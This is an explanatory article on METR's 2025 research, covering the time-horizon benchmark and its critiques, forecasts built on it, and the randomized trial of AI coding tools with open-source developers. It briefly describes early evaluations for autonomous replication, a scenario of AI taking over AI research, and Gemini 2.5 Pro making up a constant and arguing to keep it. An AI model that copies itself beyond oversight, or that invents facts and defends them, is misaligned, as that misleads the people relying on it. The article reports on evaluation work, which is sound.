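# METR in 2025: time horizons, the developer productivity trial and rising prominence

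## How METR measures AI by the length of tasks

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research and pronounced "meter", is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California. It tests what the most capable AI systems can do and whether they could cause catastrophic harm. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, and told TIME that "being an independent voice" was a big factor in the move. The group started as ARC Evals, a small project at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit then headed by Paul Christiano. In its early tests, the group looked for "autonomous replication", a model's ability to keep running on a cloud server, obtain money and make copies of itself. In December 2023 the project became a separate organisation and took its present name.

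Donors fund METR's work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its best-known grant, about $17 million from a group of philanthropists. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. By the start of 2025 it had tested OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview and two generations of Anthropic's Claude, in partnership with the developers. According to METR's *Evaluation reports*, it was not paid for these tests. The field was still young, and *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024) reported that governments and companies were relying on tests that were far from ready.

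During 2025 METR produced three kinds of evidence. A benchmark study compared models released over six years, so it can show a trend, but only on test tasks. A randomized trial of AI tools with experienced programmers can show how the tools affected those programmers' ordinary work. In reports on single new models, such as o3 and GPT-5, METR assessed whether the model was capable enough to be dangerous in some specified way.

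METR published the benchmark study in March. Its aim goes back to the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, in which Barnes (2024) said METR wanted a test whose score rises as models become more dangerous, and whose absolute value developers can use to determine when they need safeguards.

### Human time as the unit

Most AI benchmarks report the share of problems a model solves. This score is hard to interpret, since test designers often choose problems because current models fail them, which skews comparisons with people. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that new models solve nearly all the problems within a year or two. No single test could usefully rank both GPT-2 (2019) and o1 (late 2024).

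In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI models in human working time. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The hour in a one-hour time horizon is how long a task takes a person, which METR uses as a gauge of difficulty. It is not how long an AI system can run unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

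### The tasks and the people who timed them

METR used 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems, each designed to take an expert eight hours. None of these tasks took less than a minute, and models from before 2023 fail almost all tasks longer than that, so METR wrote 66 single-step questions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, called the Software Atomic Actions suite (SWAA).

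One SWAA task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules from examples in the second format. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, using custom code for graphics processors. Kwa and colleagues judge that tasks of around an hour are the shortest that could be economically valuable on their own.

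A computer program scores every task, and at least one person has completed each one. METR keeps most of the tasks private to lower the risk that models are trained on them.

The lengths come from human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people. The study used over 800 of them, totalling 2,529 hours, by people with an average of about five years of relevant experience. For HCAST, METR hired professionals, who worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems while software recorded their screens. They earned bonuses for finishing and for beating the others' times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If two people needed 30 minutes and 120 minutes, the task's length would be 60 minutes.

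This procedure has some weaknesses, most of which the team points out. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and the HCAST calculation excludes failures. The length of an HCAST task that most people failed is therefore based only on the few who finished. Some baseliners also gave up on tasks they seemed able to complete. Twenty-one HCAST tasks had no usable baseline, so researchers estimated their lengths from looser trial runs and similar tasks. The team assigned RE-Bench tasks a length of eight hours because the experts were told to get the best result they could, not to finish quickly. METR's own employees timed the SWAA questions on a web page whose clock stopped when they answered.

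The baseliners had the relevant professional skills but had never seen the code before. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project.

### From passes and failures to minutes

A language model by itself only produces text, so to attempt these tasks it needs a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. The model and scaffold together make an *agent*. METR's basic scaffold let the model write one command, ran it, returned the output and repeated this until the model submitted an answer or used up its budget. Each agent made about eight attempts at each task.

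The team then scored every attempt as a pass or a failure. Many tasks have a clear right answer. For tasks with a continuous score, the team set the pass mark at human level, which for RE-Bench was the average score of experts who had spent seven to nine hours. Under this strict rule, an agent that gets most of the way through an eight-hour problem receives no credit. When the team tried partial credit instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest model at the time, was nearly two hours, about double the main estimate. They preferred the strict rule, reasoning that averaging a score of 50% is easier than matching a human half the time.

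For each agent the researchers then fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The fitting procedure finds the two quantities that describe the agent, which are its 50% time horizon, *h*, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 15 minutes to an hour lowers the value inside σ by as much as going from one hour to four.

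A hypothetical agent with *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 0.86, using natural logarithms, has about a 77% chance of succeeding at a 15-minute task, since log 60 − log 15 is about 1.39, multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.19, and σ(1.19) is about 77%. Its chance is 50% on a one-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the *t* at which *p* is 0.8, is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 17 seconds, but that figure should not be treated as a measurement. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require a great many very short tasks with almost no errors in them.

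The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. That theory infers a question's difficulty from who gets it right. Kwa and colleagues instead measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so an agent's horizon is in minutes and does not depend on how the other agents did. They also gave less weight to tasks from large families of near-duplicates, such as crosswords of different sizes.

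The time a task takes humans predicts AI success fairly well on average. The logarithm of that time accounts for about 83% of the variation in tasks' success rates, averaged over all the models. It is a rougher guide to how one agent will do on one task. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes by this method. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore depends on both which tasks a model can do and how reliably it does them.

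### Results, in two versions

The study has two versions, whose numbers differ. In the March version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at around 50 minutes in the summary and 59 minutes in the detailed comparison, and it had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The team plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. The horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

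The later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It adds o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, with a horizon of around 110 minutes. The doubling time in this version is 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240, and 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The longest measured horizon roughly doubled between the two versions, while the estimated long-run trend hardly changed.

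Average success rates on each collection show where the gains came from:

| Model | SWAA (seconds) | HCAST (1 minute to about 30 hours) | RE-Bench (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 97% | 30% | 2% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | not reported | 65% | 40% |

SWAA was useful for the oldest models but could no longer distinguish between the newer ones. On HCAST, o3 was only seven points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between them was large on RE-Bench, which contributes just seven tasks.

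The researchers are more confident in the slope of the line than in any one model's horizon, because tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to pick tasks that were easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would shift the line up without changing its slope. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers randomly resampled the data 10,000 times, first by task family, then by task, then by individual run.

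The slope is also uncertain because it rests on few models. With only HCAST and RE-Bench, and only models from 2023 on, the March version gives a doubling time of 191 days and the later version gives 172. With 2024 models alone, the figure drops to about three months. The team could not tell whether progress had sped up in 2024 or a handful of points had fallen that way by chance. This matters a great deal when extending the line to month-long tasks, as the paper does, because an error in the doubling time, unlike one in the starting point, grows with every doubling.

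The researchers also read transcripts and sorted 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an o1 agent according to what went wrong. The GPT-4 agent kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in two. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's, although the tasks o1 failed were harder. Newer models also used tools more competently and made fewer logical errors, but they still did badly on tasks that gave no feedback on whether an answer was right. Even in successful runs, agents tended to guess the commands for an unfamiliar interface and open the manual in the same folder only after an error.

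### The authors' own checks

All of these results come from tidy problems with automatic scoring, while most programming work is messy and can't be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues ran several checks on whether the trend would hold on other kinds of tasks.

METR repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source projects, for which human annotators had estimated how long each repair would take. Growth was again exponential, but the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks in the March version, or 143 in the later one. METR suspected that the annotators' estimates explained the difference. When it had contractors do four of the repairs marked as under 15 minutes, the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy tasks take longer than their labels indicate, then the horizons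 of weaker models, which solve mainly easy tasks, are underestimated, and growth looks faster than it was. Consistent with this, Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. The check therefore supports exponential growth but provides little evidence about its rate.

The team also tested how "messiness" affects agents' performance. They listed 16 features that make real work awkward, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or a mistake that cannot be undone, and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each feature it had. Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, losing roughly 8% in success rate for each point. But the trend over time was similar for the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rose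 by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

This is only partly reassuring, because even the messier half of the tasks was not very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR would give "write a good research paper" a score between 9 and 15. These tasks therefore could not show whether progress is slower on work that messy.

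In the last check, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted five real issues from an internal METR code repository. Contractors who worked on some of the same issues took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. In the clearest case, a maintainer took five minutes to add simple comments across ten files, while a contractor took an hour and a half. The AI agents failed in all 30 attempts. A five-minute task should have been easy for these models, so their failure fit the contractor's time better than the maintainer's. Roughly the same was true of the other issues.

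Five issues are a small sample, but if the ratio is anywhere near typical, it changes how useful a given time horizon is to an employer. A task that takes a capable outsider an hour might take someone who knows the code between three and 12 minutes.

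## What forecasters made of the trend, and the objections to it

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to estimate when a model would have a 50% chance of finishing a software task that takes a person a month (counted as 167 working hours). Their central estimate was mid-2029, or sooner if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A one-month task, counted as 167 hours, is about 91 times as long, or roughly 6.5 doublings. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, those would take 3.7 years, so models would reach one-month tasks around the end of 2028. At the faster rate of one every four months, they would take 2.2 years, which gives mid-2027. The paper's central date of mid-2029 is later because its extrapolation starts from the fitted line, and o3 lay above that line. Mid-2029 implies a starting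 point of about an hour in April 2025, nearly one doubling below o3.

### Forecasts built on the trend

The best-known forecast to use the trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Kokotajlo's team thought each doubling might take less time than the last, which would make growth faster than exponential. Even a mild version of this assumption has large effects. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 6.5 doublings take about 20 months instead of the 26 they would take at a constant pace, and the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months.

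One reason to expect such a curve is that an AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length. Its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. Thomas Kwa, the time-horizon paper's first author, called this a good argument in a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limitations, but added that there is little data on how sharply the curve will bend. In the later forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changing that one parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models to METR's results. They matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

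By November 2026 the AI Futures Project was relying mainly on other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's separate estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

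Ryan Greenblatt (2025) also used the trend to check earlier expectations, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was probably a little faster than before.

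Ajeya Cotra's forecast missed in the other direction. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That month Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast was much too low. METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would still be failing half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months. This argument did not depend on the 12-hour estimate, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

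The graph also became well known outside forecasting. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" in 2025 and compared the graph to Moore's law in 2026. The paper also credits the graph with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that on some days the whole tech world seemed to be waiting for the graph's next update.

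### Objections and replies

The results that got the most attention depended on very few tasks. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 mostly fell. A developer could therefore move its model up the graph by training on a handful of similar problems. Commenters replied that METR's error bars already show how limited the data are. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote in the METR note that the number of tasks had been fine at first but was becoming a problem because the suite had too few tasks longer than two hours.

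In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons using only the tasks that METR keeps private. Most horizons moved by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few public research problems in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them and suspects that the drop reflects noise in a small sample.

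In Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin argued that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it drew its baseliners from too narrow a pool. Kwa concedes much of the point about realism in the METR note. Developers train their models heavily on problems that a program can grade, and all of METR's tasks are of that kind. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would need to build more realistic tasks than the developers do, which Kwa considers hard. The narrow pool matters less for the trend. Kwa expects top engineers would beat the baseliners' times, which would shorten every horizon, but if they were faster by the same factor on short and long tasks, the doubling time would not change.

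*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tests the realism of the METR trend by comparing it with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff had given to AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derived from the trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam converted these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than using METR's measurements. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, a criticism the essay addresses. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. It is still hard to attribute all of a more than thirtyfold gap to these problems, and METR's randomized trial with open-source developers also suggests that test scores overstate usefulness at work.

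Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, probably makes AI look worse. If a person gives up after five hours, the task would probably take them longer than that, so counting the attempt would raise the task's estimated length. METR excluded such attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking them into account raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

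Human failures also matter when comparing AI with people. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is more reliable than the human baseliners. The horizon doubles every 1.9 months on that measure, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But if many people failed for irrelevant reasons, the human success rate is too low and models overtake it too early. The 1.9-month figure is therefore weak evidence about the speed of progress.

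A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the method to other fields in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). Horizons there also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed widely. According to the January METR note, horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. For video understanding, how long a task takes people barely predicted whether a model could do it, so a horizon means little there. Kwa also points to an unexplained result from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with whether a model could do it.

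The rate of progress may also differ between fields. The research institute Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields a computer can check answers, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI cautions that work without such checks may not have seen the same acceleration.

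The 50% threshold raises a different problem, because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to think about this in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

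p = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is its 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. To be 80% reliable it would have to keep to tasks of about 19 minutes, and to be 99% reliable, to tasks of about 52 seconds.

Under Ord's constant-hazard model, 80% horizons would be about a third as long as 50% horizons, but METR's are a quarter to a sixth as long. Success therefore declines more gradually with task length than the model predicts. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one AI attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An agent that fails a task will therefore often fail it again, so retrying helps less than a 50% success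 rate suggests.

Kwa argues in the METR note that a 50% horizon of a certain length does not mean people can hand over all tasks shorter than that. Some work needs a success rate above 98% before it is worth automating, particularly where mistakes are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes a person longer.

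### Level and slope

Most of these criticisms concern the level of a horizon, the number of hours METR assigns to a given model. When models will reach one-month tasks depends much more on the slope of the trend. Analysts tested both in 2026 and found the level far less stable.

METR's own curve fitting contained a mistake that affected the level of the estimates. It penalized steep curves, a technique known as regularization, which made the success curves slightly too shallow. METR corrected this on March 3, 2026, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry's METR note also describes an odd property of the method that remained. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. This is because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which moves the point where it crosses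 50% to longer tasks.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fit other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | METR |
| Correct for random error in task lengths | About 30% lower for frontier models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible | METR |
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
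| Assume a consistent error as large as the spread between people | Up to 2.3 times higher or lower | ErnestScribbler |

Some of these effects work in opposite directions, so the true time horizon could be longer or shorter than METR's figure. But in ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error common to all the horizons doesn't affect the slope of the trend. Because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, an error of a factor of two or three at one end of that range also has little effect on the slope.

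An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and growth would look slower than it is. The longest tasks also have the worst data. METR (2026) reported that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged January 2026 suite had measured human times. The rest had estimates, and Barry found that a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of four. Systematic errors in these estimates could make progress in 2025 seem to accelerate more or less than it did.

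Another objection is that equal steps on the graph may not represent equal improvements. Gregory Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one unit always means the same gain, as one degree does on a thermometer. Without such a scale, Lewis argued, people cannot establish that AI is "improving exponentially".

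Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 AI models to test the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead. Their estimate was close to METR's over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

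This mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For some of them the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals, while for the strongest models the methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability directly and rescaled it, the result was almost identical to METR's graph. The extrapolation to one-month tasks assumes that the relationship stays the same for tasks longer than those in the suite, which stops at about 30 hours, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must.

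### How the trend held up

The original suite had few tasks that take people more than eight hours, and by the end of 2025 it was close to saturation. The enlarged suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR used it to estimate a long-run doubling time of 196 days, close to the earlier figure. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated too. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that AI's most famous chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

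In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from a suite that had much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

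Had the time horizon doubled every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes, it would have reached only about 13 hours by then. A working week is roughly 40 hours, so the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 proved more accurate. Cotra had given a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about that length by the end of 2026. Going from 40 hours to one-month tasks of 167 hours takes two more doublings, which at 3.6 months each would happen around mid-2027, two years ahead of the paper's central estimate.

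The models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish for such work, where success is hard to verify.

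## The randomized trial of AI tools with open-source developers

The time-horizon study measured what AI systems could do on their own in tests. To find out how much AI helped people at work, METR ran a randomized controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decided in which cases programmers could use AI. In July 2025, METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, in which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported that AI made experienced programmers slower, although they believed it had made them faster.

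### How the trial worked

The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, including scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the developers had five years of experience with their project, and the projects were about ten years old and had over 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on, such as bugs or new features. METR asked them to split anything longer than two hours into smaller pieces. For each issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on that issue. The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

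On issues where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it would not help. METR gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and brief training in how to use it. They mostly used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other issues, they could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but could still use search engines. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had actively worked on each issue, including time spent on changes after code review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

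Earlier field studies had counted output, such as lines of code or pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept, or "merge". AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for instance if it writes longer code or if developers split one change into several pull requests. METR's trial guards against this because the developers listed their issues before the coin flip that decided whether they could use AI for each one. They also made their forecasts before the coin flip, so METR could use them as a measure of difficulty that AI use had not affected.

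### Slower work that felt faster

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR asked outside experts to predict the result from a detailed description of the trial and paid them more for accurate predictions.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
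| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval: +2% to +39%) |

The developers' forecasts of how long issues would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long issues from short ones. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on roughly the third of issues where they expected the largest savings. But they expected AI to save time overall when it actually slowed them down, and using it for weeks barely changed that belief.

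A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, of 34%. By chance, though, the issues in the AI group were slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here *T* is the time an issue took, *F* is the developer's forecast of its time without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. Random variation is *ε*, and the fitting procedure finds *α*, *β* and *δ*. Because the equation uses logarithms, e^β is the ratio of time with AI allowed to time without it, for issues with the same forecast. A *β* of about 0.17 gives a ratio of 1.19, or 19% more time. As a rough check, dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts, 116/106, gives 1.22, so the difference in difficulty explains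 most of the gap between 34% and 19%.

METR had 128 of the developers' screen recordings labelled in detail and analysed the 74 that passed its quality checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. The labellers started with the shorter recordings, so these shares may not hold for longer issues.

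### Possible explanations

In the first version of the paper, Becker and colleagues considered 20 factors that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell whether the other nine mattered. A revision two weeks later added a tenth unclear factor, that developers who relied heavily on AI might have declined to take part. The trial was too small to test each factor properly, and the team called this part of the analysis speculative.

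Overoptimism is the first of the five factors with support. Permission to use AI could slow developers down even though they could always choose not to use it, because someone who wrongly believes that AI is saving them time will keep using it.

The developers also knew their projects very well, which left less room for AI to help. They slowed down more on kinds of work they had often done before and issues they could complete from memory. AI was more useful for unfamiliar work. One developer, using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought the issue would have taken three more hours without AI.

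Much of what the developers knew was not written down, so the AI lacked it. One developer said that a particular line of code had to stay to handle an odd case of backwards compatibility, and that a model could not have that information. Developers also said AI did worse in large, complex projects, where it sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code.

The last supported factor is unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. All of them reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand.

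Some of the unclear factors make it uncertain whether time is the right measure. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they used AI. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16) or wordier code, but if some of it was useful extra work, the times understate what AI contributed. Some developers also found that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have been trading some speed for easier work.

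### Criticisms and participants' accounts

The trial randomized 246 issues, which is enough to detect an effect on its 16 developers, but so small a group is weaker evidence about developers in general. The interval also comes close to zero, and it widened somewhat when Becker and colleagues allowed for chance in which developers took part. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the large savings people expected than for a slowdown of any particular size. The 19% figure uses all 246 issues, not only 74 samples, as a commenter on the blog of Tsai (2025) claimed. There were 74 labelled recordings that passed the quality checks.

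The programmer Simon Willison pointed to a learning curve, since 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. The data give this only limited support. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each developer's first eight issues with AI made little difference. The paper first reported a speedup of about 25% for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but a second developer later told METR they had misreported their experience and belonged in that group too. Including them reduced the speedup to roughly zero, though two developers are too few to show the effect of much longer practice.

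Self-reported times do not seem to have distorted the result. On issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the times developers reported and 25% based on the length of the recordings. Developers used AI against the rules in only three of 54 labelled recordings, and METR had already excluded one participant for widespread cheating.

Critics noted that the projects were unusually large and mature, which limits where the result applies but does not make it wrong. Becker and colleagues wrote that their findings are consistent with AI substantially speeding up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

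Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript, contributed 19 tasks to the trial and later described it in an essay. When asked to write large numbers of tests, the AI agent did not follow conventions visible in neighbouring files. Gemini 2.5 Pro made up a constant that is not in the web standards and argued for keeping it. One test-writing task took four hours and 20 minutes instead of the expected hour. Denicola found repetitive work more fun with AI but doubted that it was faster, and in retrospect he was not surprised that AI was "a drag on velocity, while subjectively feeling like a speedup".

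Denicola had little experience with coding agents before the trial, but did not think this explained much, because Cursor's agent was easy to learn. Denicola thought it was more promising to run many agents at once and review one agent's work while the others continued. The trial was not designed to measure this way of working.

Quentin Anthony, one of four participants who were faster with AI, sped up by 38%. Participants averaged only about 15 completed issues each, so any one person's figure is very uncertain. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), Anthony blamed the general slowdown on developers treating AI as "a magic bullet", not on a lack of skill. This explanation fits the evidence on overoptimism.

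### What METR claimed and how others reported it

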